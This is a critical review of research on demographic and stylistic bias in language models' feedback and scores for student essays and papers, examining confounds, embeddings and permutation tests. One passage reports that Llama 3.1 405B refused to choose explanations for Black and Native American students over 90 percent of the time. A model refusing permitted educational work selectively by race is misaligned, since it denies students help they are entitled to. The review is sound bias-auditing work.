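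The Stanford results allow a similar check for race. The White label also raised the share of words from the Black list, by 0.35 points, about a fifth of the 1.87 points that the Black label added. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 1.5 points between Black and White. The same subtraction gives 1.7 points for Hispanic and White, 1.1 for Asian and White, and 0.9 for female and male. The presence of an added sentence cannot explain these gaps, because both prompts in each comparison contain a short sentence about the student's identity. It also cannot explain the gaps for motivation (3.3 points) and achievement (6.6 points).

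The paired sentences are not perfectly parallel, though. "Black / African American" is longer than "White", and "American" is one of the 20 typical words for the Black label, perhaps just because the models repeated it from the prompt. The typical words for the English learner label also include "English" and "language", which are both in the label.

The English learner and learning disability labels have no opposite label to compare them with, so the mere addition of a sentence may explain part of their effect. This seems a more serious problem for learning disability, because seven of that label's 20 words are also on the unmotivated list, including "let's", "great" and "we". Describing a student as motivated raised the share of unmotivated words by about a point, which suggests that the models may get chummier whenever a prompt describes a person. It's harder to see why an arbitrary sentence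 would make them write about verbs, tenses and plurals, as the English learner label does. A placebo label, such as a sentence about where the student sits, would have helped settle this.

The researchers also counted the words in the same comments from which they had chosen them. A word that was more common with one label by chance could get onto that label's list and then inflate its share. With 2,400 essay-and-model combinations for each label, this probably didn't inflate the results much. But choosing words for their sensitivity to labels makes one of the paper's comparisons unfair. The effects of the labels were often about ten times as large as those of the students' real characteristics or the essays' qualities, which is roughly what one would expect with words chosen this way. It doesn't show that labels matter ten times as much as writing for feedback in general.

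The word lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the writing task. When the researchers analysed the community service letters and the Mars essays separately, only 24 to 38 percent of the top words for these labels matched, compared with 63 to 72 percent for the labels about learning needs and motivation. They note that many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms. Still, it is easier to mention family responsibilities or young Black leaders in feedback on a letter about volunteering than in feedback on an essay about a rock formation.

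### One sentence for each label

Each label had only one wording, so it is unclear whether "my student, who is Black" would produce the same shift as "The student is Black / African American." Tan and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black names raised the share of words from the Black list. The researchers had fixed the list before applying it to these new comments, so the inflation described above doesn't affect this result. But the effects of names were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. A name is a weaker signal than an explicit statement, so this test doesn't show what effect a paraphrase would have.

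Cheng and colleagues asked models to describe people, using six prompts that differed in wording and length, and found no significant differences between prompts in the typical words of the descriptions. This is somewhat reassuring, but each prompt asked for a portrayal of a member of a particular group, so identity was the main subject of the text whatever the phrasing. In essay feedback, the model must also respond to an entire essay, and the phrasing of the student's identity may matter more.

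### When a label justifies different help

A teacher might well want a student who is learning English to get more comments on verb tenses. The baseline prompt also asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, so a model that ignored an English learner designation would arguably be following the instructions badly. The same applies to learning disability, achievement and motivation, and the last two aren't demographic groups.

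This defence doesn't work for race and sex. Being Hispanic is not a writing need, and any missing capital letters were equally visible when the prompt said the student was White. The comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian labels with White, and of female with male, are therefore the experiment's clearest evidence of demographic bias, although the effects they show are among the smaller ones.

Tan and colleagues write that adapting feedback to who the student is may be better than pedagogical "blindness", provided that developers are open about how their tools adapt. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, argues that a teacher decides from knowledge of the individual student, while the models apply a pattern to everyone with the same label. For English learners, the extra comments on grammar seem easier to defend than the missing comments on argument,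 because being an English learner is no reason to think that a student's reasoning needs less work.

Teachers can avoid some of this by describing a goal instead of a category. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she might say a student usually writes one to three sentences and should work up to four or five.

### Other kinds of feedback and newer models

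A label's effect in one task may not carry over to another. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2025) tested how models chose or wrote explanations for students with 27 different characteristics. In the writing task, readability was the outcome instead of a possible confound. They measured each explanation's difficulty by averaging its Flesch-Kincaid grade with the results of two similar formulas. GPT-4o chose harder explanations for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but when it wrote the explanations itself, it followed the stereotype and wrote simpler ones for disabled students.

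Weissburg and colleagues told the models to go by their "estimation" of the student's abilities but gave them only a label to base it on. This almost forces the models to stereotype, though a tutoring tool may be in a similar position when a new student starts using it. Replacing "student" with "person" or "individual" changed the results little. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90 percent of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20 percent of the time for everyone else. The bias scores leave out these refusals, so they miss what may have been the largest effect of race on the model's responses.

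They also found that income had the highest average bias, and race and sex the lowest. This ranking is hard to interpret because the paper's formula divides each result by the spread among the labels in its category. If a category has two labels, a difference of a tenth of a school grade and a difference of four grades both become scores of −1 and +1.

Other studies put the identity cue in the essay or in an image instead of in a description of the student. *GenAI is Racist. Period* (Mishra, Warr and Oster, 2024) used two short essays on "How I prepare to learn" that were identical except that one student warmed up with rap and the other with classical music. The essay itself changes, so this isn't a pure label swap, and a grader might think the choice of music affects how well someone prepares to learn. *Implicit Biases in Large Vision–Language Models in Classroom Contexts* (Baldwin, 2025)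 placed lecture excerpts inside classroom images and asked ChatGPT-4o to rate only the lecture. The ratings varied with the race and sex of the teacher in the picture, which prompt wording can't explain because the cue was visual.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Stanford essay experiment on current models, and the four it used all date from 2024 or earlier. The nearest test of newer models is *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026), in which models rated teachers from 669 classroom transcripts. On a seven-point scale for classroom management, the models gave lower ratings when the prompt described the teacher as a White woman than as a Black man. The gap was 0.47 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.17 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.16 for GPT-5. Sentences about the teacher's experience changed the ratings more, by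 0.37 to 1.06 points.

This design avoids two of the problems with the essay experiment. Both prompts included a description, so the presence of one can't explain the gap. The researchers also ran the prompt twice with no description, and these three models' average ratings differed by at most 0.03 points between runs. The higher ratings for the Black teacher resemble the generosity that Harber and colleagues found in human teachers, but the comparison changed race and sex together, so either could have caused the difference.

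## An audit of gender cues in 600 essays, examined for confounds

Du and colleagues also changed several things at once in their audit of gender bias, which was accepted at a 2026 conference on AI in education. They studied written comments, not scores. From a public collection of about 24,000 argumentative student essays, they picked 600 that contain gendered words, half with male words such as "he" and half with female words such as "mother". Even in these essays, such words make up only 0.84 percent of the text, or three or four words in an essay of 400.

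In the first experiment, the researchers replaced each gendered word in the essays with its partner from a list of 192 word pairs, mostly pronouns, family words and occupations. For example, "All he cares about is Seagoing Cowboys" became "All she cares about is Seagoing Cowgirls". The 300 essays with male words got a female version, and the 300 with female words got a male one. Each model commented on both versions of every essay.

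The second experiment was a label swap on all 600 essays, with a neutral version alongside the prompts about John and Emily:

| Version | School | Student | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | all-boys | John | his |
| Female | all-girls | Emily | her |
| Neutral | mixed gender | Alex | their |

The six models were GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's small Llama 3 8B, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen. The researchers kept the default settings for randomness, as most teachers would. Each model wrote 1,200 comments for the first experiment and 1,800 for the second. These were too many to compare by eye, so the researchers needed a measure that a computer could calculate.

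### Turning comments into distances

To turn the comments into embeddings, the researchers used a separate model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists of numbers. Each list works like an arrow, except that the arrow points through thousands of dimensions instead of three. Cosine distance measures how much the directions of two arrows u and v differ:

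cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives u · v. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. If one comment had the embedding (3, 4) and another had (4, 3), then u · v would be 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths would be 5, and the distance would be 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

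The researchers also calculated Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between the tips of the arrows, and took its agreement with cosine distance as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1. For arrows of that length, the Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so the two measures were almost certain to agree.

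Some distance between comments is inevitable, so the researchers used a permutation test to judge whether the gender cues had added to it. As they describe it, the test for the word swaps works like this:

1. Measure the distance between the comment on each original essay and the comment on its swapped version, and average over the 300 essays.
2. Mix all 600 comments, deal them at random into two piles of 300, pair the piles off and average the distances again.
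3. Repeat the shuffle 5,000 times.
4. See how far the real average lies from the shuffled ones. If hardly any shuffle gives such an extreme value, the difference is statistically significant.

They then expressed the gap between the real and shuffled averages as Cohen's d. For cosine distance, the results were:

| Model | Male words made female | Female words made male | John–Emily | John–Alex | Emily–Alex |
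|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.257 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.004 | 0.618 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.294 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.281 | −0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.288 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.269 | 0.017 | 1.192 | 0.915 | 1.058 |

Replacing male words with female ones changed the comments of all six models, with p-values below 0.001. The reverse replacement had no significant effect on cosine distance. The prompt labels affected the comments of three models and apparently had no effect on the other three. Du and colleagues conclude that gender bias is deeply embedded in all six models, and that some have guardrails that work only when a prompt explicitly states the student's gender.

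### Cowboys and cowgirls

In the word-swap experiment, the prompt didn't mention the writer. The "he" who cares about Seagoing Cowboys is somebody the student is writing about, and a boy or a girl could have written either version. A change in the comments is therefore a reaction to the essay's content, and it is demographic bias only if the models guess the writer's sex from the characters. They may well do that, since students often write about people of their own gender, but this experiment can't distinguish such a guess from a reaction to the content alone.

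The swaps also changed more than gender. The Seagoing Cowboys were real men who looked after livestock on ships after the Second World War. A student who calls them Seagoing Cowgirls seems to have misread the source, and a good teacher might point that out. If the word list left names unchanged, some essays would also have called Luke, one of these cowboys, "she".

Even a model that judged both versions identically would probably write different comments, because feedback repeats words from the essay. One sample comment from GPT-4o mini begins "I can see that you're passionate about the Seagoing Cowgirls". Changing "Cowgirls" to "Cowboys" would change the comment's embedding without changing the praise.

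Du and colleagues write that the test allows for quoted text because the shuffled comparisons draw on all the essays. That accounts for ordinary variation in what the comments quote, but not for the swapped words. Before the shuffle, every comparison is between a comment on a "cowboys" version and a comment on a "cowgirls" version. Afterward, about half the comparisons are between two comments from the same side. So if the comments repeat the swapped words, the unshuffled average will be larger than the shuffled ones, whether or not the models' feedback is biased by gender.

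*FairPair* (2024) proposes a bias test for text generators that solves this problem by comparing two texts only after both refer to the same person. An auditor could do the same here by running the comment on the original essay through the same list of 192 pairs, so that "Cowboys" becomes "Cowgirls", and only then measuring its distance from the comment on the swapped essay. Any distance beyond run-to-run variation would have to come from something other than the echo of the essay's gendered words.

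The uniformity of the results also makes echoing a likely explanation. For all six models, the real average exceeded the shuffled one by between 0.0075 and 0.0107. The models come from four companies, range from a small open model to one of Google's largest, and reacted very differently in the prompt experiment. It would be much less surprising for such different models to repeat the same words from the same essays than to have almost exactly the same amount of gender bias.

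The asymmetry between the two directions must come from the essays, because cosine distance is symmetric and the two halves of the experiment used different essays. The distance between a comment on the "cowboys" version and one on the "cowgirls" version is the same whichever version the student wrote. Du and colleagues instead link the asymmetry to earlier findings that models default to the masculine and attach male stereotypes to women more readily than female stereotypes to men.

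In the cowboy essays, the swap changes the name of the topic, which a comment can hardly avoid mentioning. One essay with female words evaluates an article about Venus and refers to its author as "she", but a comment on it can discuss the evidence without using a pronoun. If many of the 300 male-word essays were about cowboys and few of the female-word essays had a gendered topic, echoing alone would produce the asymmetry. The authors' explanation could still be partly right, because "Seagoing Cowgirls" is a stranger phrase than "Seagoing Cowboys" and models may react to that. Repeating the analysis without the cowboy essays would be an easy check.

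Readability is not a problem here. The swaps don't change sentence length, and even if every swapped word gained a syllable, as "man" does when it becomes "woman", the Flesch-Kincaid grade would rise by only 11.8 × 0.0084, or about a tenth of a grade. Grammar is a slightly bigger concern. "Her" should become "his" in "her hair" but "him" in "inform her", so a plain word list that always replaces it with the same word would get one of them wrong. But such errors would arise mainly when female words were changed to male ones, and the comments barely changed in that direction.

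### John, Emily and Alex

A teacher might mention a student's name, pronoun and school together, and Du and colleagues chose this combination because guides to prompting tell teachers to provide context. This makes the experiment realistic, but it also makes it hard to tell which cue affected the feedback. A model could be reacting to the name, or to a presumed type of school, since all-girls schools are uncommon in the United States and often private.

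The name matters because two stories about the same named person can have more similar embeddings than two stories with the same events. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) tested several embedding models, including the one in this audit, on three tiny stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird down and eats it. The first story's embedding was more similar to the third's (0.81, where 1 means the same direction) than to the second's (0.74).

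They then replaced only the names of people and countries in summaries of films and books. Versions of the same summary had an average similarity of 0.78 for films and 0.80 for books, or cosine distances of about 0.2. The average distance between GPT-5 mini's comments in the noise check described below was 0.16. Plot summaries repeat names constantly, while a comment may use the student's name once or never, so the effect on feedback is surely smaller. But the prompt labels raised the average distance by only 0.004 to 0.03 in the models that reacted, and writing "Great work, Emily!" instead of "Great work, John!" could account for some of that increase. It might even explain why half the models seemed not to react, if those models don't address students by name. Counting the names in the comments would settle this, and so would deleting them before computing the embeddings, as Manchanda and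 Shivaswamy recommend.

The neutral prompt, which names the student Alex, is a partial check on the wording. For GPT-4o mini, the three sets of comments were roughly equally far apart, with effects of 0.618 between John and Emily, 0.558 between John and Alex, and 0.680 between Emily and Alex. One would expect this if replacing any name, pronoun and school with any others moved the comments by about the same amount. If the model placed students on a scale from male to female, with Alex somewhere in the middle, John's comments should be much further from Emily's than from Alex's.

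There are still two reasons not to dismiss gender. First, with "their" and a "mixed gender school", the Alex prompt may suggest a non-binary student, so the triangle could reflect reactions to three genders. Second, the John–Emily effect was the largest of the three for both GPT-5 mini and Llama, even though "all-boys school" and "all-girls school" are more alike as phrases than either is like "mixed gender school". If only wording mattered, that effect would more likely be the smallest. Some of the effect is probably a reaction to gender or single-sex schooling, and some to the different words. We can't tell from the experiment how much is due to each, because it has no comparison between two boys. If John and Michael, both at all-boys schools, had received comments as different as John's and Emily's, the gender interpretation would be hard to defend.

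### The same essay twice

Du and colleagues adapted their method from *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, in which Borchers and Shou (2025) removed pieces of information from prompts about 75 maths tutoring situations to see whether the models' advice changed. That study didn't control for run-to-run variation, so Du and colleagues submitted the 300 original essays with male words a second time and compared the two sets of comments. They did not do the same for the female-word essays or for the prompts about John, Emily and Alex.

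The real and shuffled averages in this check were almost equal. For GPT-5 mini they were 0.1610 and 0.1612, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were both 0.1514. The authors take this as evidence that randomness doesn't explain their main results.

But if the test works as described, the two numbers shouldn't be nearly equal. The real average should pair two comments on the same essay, while the shuffled averages mostly pair comments on different essays. Two comments on one student's cowboy essay should be much more alike than a comment on cowboys and a comment on Venus, so the real average should be clearly lower. Borchers and Shou found that pattern in 12 of their 15 tests, where advice on the same situation was more similar than advice paired at random.

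The word-swap results raise the same question, because the real average was higher than the shuffled one. Read literally, this means that comments on two versions of an essay that differ by a handful of words were less alike than comments on unrelated essays. That is hard to believe of any of the six models.

What, then, does the statistic pair? One possibility is that it averages over every combination of a first-run comment with a second-run comment, and not just over the matching ones. With 300 essays there are 90,000 combinations, and only 300 of them involve the same essay twice. Shuffling leaves about 150 such pairs between the piles. If comments on the same essay are, say, 0.1 closer than comments on different essays, losing 150 close pairs raises the average by 0.1 × 150 ÷ 90,000, or about 0.0002. That is the gap for GPT-5 mini. (The fit isn't perfect, because the small gaps for Gemini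 and Llama go the other way.)

The p-values support the same conclusion. GPT-5 mini's gap of 0.0002 has a p-value of 0.036. Judging by the reported effect sizes, single distances vary by about 0.037, so an average of 300 random pairs would vary by about 0.002 from one shuffle to the next. A gap a tenth that size should have a p-value of around 0.9. An average over 90,000 combinations varies far less, so a tiny gap could be significant. Oddly, equally tiny gaps in the prompt experiment do have p-values of around 0.9. Perhaps the two calculations differed, or the comments were in a different order in each file. The paper links to a code repository, which should show how the average was computed.

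The results of the noise check also differ between the text and the table. In the text, two models, Gemini and Llama, have marginally significant differences, with d below 0.02. In the table, GPT-5 mini is a third model with a p-value below 0.05, and its d is −2.28. GPT-4o mini has a d of −1.81. These two values seem to be on a different scale from the others. Borchers and Shou divided the gap by the spread of the shuffled averages, which makes a d of about 2 barely significant, but the other values in the audit make sense only if they divided by the spread of single distances. None of this changes the main findings, but it suggests that somebody should rerun the analysis.

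If the statistic does average over all combinations, the audit still measures whether two batches of comments differ as groups. The noise check shows that two runs on the same essays hardly differ by this measure. The smallest shift from replacing male words with female ones was 0.0075, 25 times the largest gap in the noise check, so chance is a poor explanation for the word-swap result, as the authors argue. Comments echoing the swapped words are still a good explanation, because the noise check reran the same essays and had no swapped words to echo.

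*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that avoids the confusion over pairs. The auditor submits one prompt many times and a changed version equally often. Similarities among the replies to the first prompt show how much the model varies by itself, and the auditor compares them with the similarities between replies to the two prompts. If the change has no effect, all the replies come from the same source and are interchangeable, so the auditor can shuffle them. Comments on an essay about cowboys and an essay about Venus are not interchangeable. Du and colleagues shuffled across essays because swapping the labels within one pair leaves its distance unchanged. That is true with one comment per version, but with several, an auditor can shuffle within each essay.

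### Supportive and controlling comments

Two of the researchers independently read samples from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to see how the comments differed. They thought the feedback given in response to female cues was warmer and more personal but also bossier. Emily was told to "Avoid overly complex sentences", while John got suggestions that began with "You could". The researchers connect this to research on motivation, which finds that people do better when they feel some control over their work. They fear that AI feedback will steer boys towards independence and girls towards compliance, since teachers often pass it on with few changes.

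To support this reading, they counted features in 50 samples, including supportive phrases ("you could explore") and controlling ones ("you must"). Their main figures, all per 100 words, were:

| Feature | Model and experiment | Male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive phrasing | GPT-4o mini, prompt labels | 28 | 27.1 | 25.5 |
| Academic words | GPT-4o mini, prompt labels | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.15 |
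| Academic words | Llama 3 8B, word swaps | 7.95 | 7.7 | – |
| "I" and similar | GPT-4o mini, prompt labels | 0.08 | 0.16 | – |
| "You" and similar | Llama 3 8B, word swaps | 8.54 | 15.78 | – |

Most of these differences are tiny. Comments to John were about 3 percent more supportive than those to Emily, and comments to Alex were less supportive than either, which doesn't fit an explanation based on boys versus girls. A rate of 28 supportive phrases per 100 words also seems impossibly high, so the unit may be wrong. With rates this close, one could probably pick excerpts in which Emily gets gentle suggestions and John gets orders. The researchers also drew their examples from parts of the data where the groups differed most clearly, which would tend to exaggerate any difference.

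The last row is the exception, because echoing can't easily explain why Llama used "you" and similar words almost twice as often when male words in the essay had become female. The excerpts suggest that Llama changed whom it was addressing. In the male version's excerpt it writes about "the student", as if reporting to a teacher, and in the female version's it talks to the student directly. Llama might be reacting to an essay about girls, or it might switch between the two forms of address at random. Counting "you" in both runs of the male-word essays could help to tell these explanations apart, since it would show how much the rate changes when the essay doesn't.

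## Experiments that keep the content fixed and change the writing style

In experiments on style, a researcher writes one text in several styles, checks that the content is still the same, and compares a model's judgements of the versions. Du and colleagues' word swaps, by contrast, changed the content of the essays slightly and left the style alone.

These experiments estimate b in the equation, the points a model awards for style, not t, its reaction to the writer's group. Whether those points put any group at a disadvantage also depends on how that group writes.

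### Did the content survive?

It is hard to check that a rewrite has changed only the style of an essay and not its content. *Content vs. Form* used GPT-4o to rewrite about 20,000 US school essays at six levels of writing quality. One student had written that some people want teachers to design summer projects so that students can learn over the summer. In the lowest version, students "gotta" do the projects, and in the highest, teachers design them to provide "a structured opportunity for summer learning". The student never mentioned structure, and a marker might well give credit for it.

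The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each rewrite with its original and discarded those whose content had changed. They discarded 3.4 percent of rewrites at level four, 4.0 percent at the top level, and about half a percent or less at the four other levels. GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so it may have missed the kinds of additions it tends to make.

People also make mistakes when they rewrite text by hand. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues manually replaced dialect features in students' answers. One student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", meaning that nobody can pay more than $12. The standardised version was "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which means the opposite.

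Even when a rewrite preserves the content, it may change more than one feature of style. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to damage texts in one respect at a time. When instructed to add spelling and punctuation errors, it wrote "tuors" and "trainning" as intended, but it also removed capital letters from the starts of sentences. The paper notes that a model sensitive to grammar could react to the missing capitals.

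### Essay penalties despite instructions

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote 60 correct answers in standard academic English: 20 in mathematics, 20 in programming, and 20 argumentative essays on social topics. They then wrote three altered versions of each. One had errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, one was informal, and one imitated a non-native speaker. The informal version of one algebra answer had "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version had "2x is becoming 8".

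Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, style or informal language. They penalised the essays anyway:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | d, Llama | Points lost, Qwen | d, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
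| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the penalty was significant in only one of the 12 combinations, where Qwen took an average of 0.4 points off maths answers with non-native phrasing.

The paper's explanation for this contrast is that essays are more subjective. That is probably part of it, but all the original maths answers were also correct, and the models gave most maths answers nearly full marks whatever their style. Style might matter more for a half-right answer, when the grader has to guess how much the student understood.

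A Cohen's d of 0.8 already counts as large, and d reached 4.25 here because the essays all lost similar amounts. In this case d is the average loss divided by the spread of the losses, so it would have been infinite if Llama had taken exactly one point off every essay. Because the scores were whole numbers, only two patterns fit an average loss of 1.90 and a d of 4.25. Either 19 essays lost two points and one lost none, or 16 lost two, three lost one and one lost three. The average loss in points is a better guide to the size of the effect than d is, and nearly two points out of ten is a lot.

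Twenty essays are enough to detect a penalty this uniform, but they're a small sample, and none were written by students. The authors wrote every version and set the human scores, and nobody independent checked that the content stayed the same across versions.

Checking that a rewrite preserves the content matters more for essays than for algebra. Anyone can confirm that an algebra answer in slang still gives x = 4. But if an informal rewrite of an essay changed "studies suggest" to "everyone knows", it would also weaken the argument, and a lower score would be justified. Grammar errors are the least likely to change an argument, so the figures for them are the safest. Those figures are also the smallest, at 0.60 and 0.30 points.

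### Confident and hesitant papers

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran a much larger experiment with better checks, though on scientific papers. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four styles: native-like English, non-native-like English, a confident tone and a hesitant tone. The confident versions had more "boosters", such as "clearly", and the hesitant ones had more "hedges", such as "may" and "suggests". Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

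The researchers compared the rewrites with the originals in several ways. The average embedding similarity was at least 0.997 for all four versions. This is weaker evidence that the content stayed the same than it seems, because between 57 and 80 percent of the sentences hadn't changed at all, and embeddings can miss differences in meaning, as the stories about Alejandro and the bird showed. AlignScore, a more demanding test that estimates whether two texts are factually consistent, gave scores between 0.96 and 0.98 for three of the versions but only 0.895 for the hesitant one. Deleting the hedges and boosters raised that score to 0.935.

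Whether hedging counts as style is debatable. The researchers illustrate their method with passages from their own paper. In one passage, they write that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content. The confident version changes this to "preserves", which turns a requirement into a statement of fact. Where the original describes the researchers evaluating something, they "attempt to assess" it in the hesitant version. A reviewer who took these words literally would have some reason to score the two versions differently.

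The average scores, and the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher, were:

| Reviewer | Native / non-native score | Native / non-native higher (%) | Confident / hesitant score | Confident / hesitant higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 17 / 14 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 20 / 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 19 / 21 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 40 / 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.7 | 33 / 32 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 36 / 27 |
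| Gemma 3 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 24 / 19 | 7.2 / 6.7 | 52 / 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 / 8.0 | 19 / 17 | 8.0 / 7.7 | 36 / 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 37 / 34 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 55 / 19 |

All six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the hesitant ones, and none scored the native and non-native versions significantly differently. The gaps in average scores are modest, from 0.1 to 0.8 points, but they can still matter near an acceptance threshold. For 21 percent of the papers, Claude's scores would have led to acceptance of only the confident version, compared with 2.8 percent for only the hesitant version.

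Run-to-run variation can't explain the 0.4-point gap. When the researchers repeated reviews of the same text, the scores had a standard deviation of about half a point for four of the models and 1.24 points for Gemini. A 0.4-point gap would therefore mean little for one paper, but this gap is an average over 504 papers, which is much more stable.

It seems more accurate to say that the models mark papers down for hedging than to conclude, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues do, that confident rhetoric earns higher scores. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8, and the hesitant versions 13.6, so the hesitant versions differed much more from the originals. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. The researchers also edited hedges and boosters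 separately and resubmitted the papers to three of the models. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, but removing boosters had a significant effect only on Claude's.

To check whether the models could tell the native and non-native versions apart, the researchers told them to put substantial weight on linguistic style when assessing 126 of the papers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude and 2.2 for Gemini. These three models could evidently tell the versions apart, but the difference normally had little effect on their scores. The check is inconclusive for Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 because they had no significant preference even with the new instruction.

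The written reviews changed a little, in ways that scores alone would not show. Reviews of the native versions praised the presentation 3.0 percentage points more often and criticised it 2.4 points less often.

Readability hardly varied in the experiment. The Gunning Fog index, another formula based on sentence length and long words, was 17.4 for the native versions and 16.8 for the non-native ones. It was 17.2 for both the confident and the hesitant versions, so readability as measured by this index can't explain the effect of hedging. The experiment also can't show what would happen if one group's papers were much easier to read than another's.

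### Two meanings of "non-native"

Non-native phrasing lowered scores for essays by about a point in one study and did not lower scores for papers in the other, probably mainly because the researchers defined it differently. Jadhav and colleagues added misused articles, odd prepositions and literal translations. Macharla Vasu and colleagues allowed no errors, so their non-native versions are publishable English with a narrower vocabulary. In one example, the native version has "no straightforward matter" where the non-native version has "difficult", which many editors would prefer.

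Llama and Qwen deducted less than half as many points for grammar errors as for non-native phrasing, so errors may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps the non-native versions contained more errors or were harder to follow. The models may also have marked these essays down because the phrasing suggested a non-native writer, which would be a reaction to identity rather than style. Counting the errors in each version would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing a version with the same number of errors but no hint of a foreign language.

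The studies also differ in their models, text length and task. Peer review is only a rough guide to feedback on school essays, because hedges matter when reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims. The eighth grader who wrote "I think students should have to do community service" was not qualifying a scientific result. A model might still penalise hedging in a school essay, since a teacher who asks for persuasive writing may want a firm position, but the penalty could be much larger or smaller.

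The lack of a penalty for non-native English generalizes even less well to students who are still learning English, because they make errors, which the researchers deliberately left out.

### Changing readability directly

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did vary readability directly, in short answers to a test of personal and professional skills. A typical question describes two friends who are clashing over a group project and asks how they could have worked together better. GPT-5 mini rephrased 545 answers at higher or lower reading levels, with instructions to keep the meaning, and an automated system scored each version from 1 to 5:

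| Average Flesch-Kincaid grade | Average number of words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 49 | 3.05 |
| 7.6 | 48 | 3.10 |
| 8.6 | 48 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 49 | 3.22 |

Text that was ten school grades harder to read scored only a third of a point higher. In one answer, "outlining a rough timeline" became "make a simple plan with dates", and the answer's grade level fell from 11.7 to 2.5, but both versions scored 4.6.

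Even the small drop for the simplest versions may not be due to readability. These versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals, so they may have lost some content, and the paper reports no separate check for this. Compared with the original answers, d ranged from −0.19 to +0.10. These values aren't comparable with the 4.25 for informal essays, because they match the difference in average scores divided by the spread of scores among answers, not by the spread of the losses.

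Spelling errors had just as little effect. When the researchers randomly altered 30 percent of the characters, which turns "results" into something like "esflts", the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. It fell sharply once they altered 40 percent or more.

But this system was built to ignore writing quality, because the test isn't meant to measure it. GPT-5 models detect specific features in an answer, such as signs of collaboration, and a statistical formula fitted to human ratings turns those features into a score. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. Their results show that readability can have almost no effect on a system's scores, but a chatbot given an essay and a one-line request has no such safeguards.

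Nobody seems to have tested how a model's feedback changes when an essay's readability varies but its content, grammar and tone stay fixed. We therefore don't know how much readability alone affects the feedback, or even whether easier text gets better comments.

### Dialect

Dialect is a feature of style that is much more closely tied to group identity. Linguists have long studied reactions to it with matched-guise experiments, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects or languages and describe the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, they gave several models short sentences in African American English and in standardised American English, and asked the models to describe someone who would say them. The models associated the African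 American English versions with more negative traits.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* extended this work using 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English and standard English translations written by paid workers. When three models rated the tweets one at a time, they judged the dialect versions less articulate, with effect sizes (d) between 0.59 and 0.69. The gap in perceived determination was negligible. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps widened, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. A model may therefore penalize dialect more when a teacher pastes in several essays and asks for a ranking than when the teacher submits them separately.

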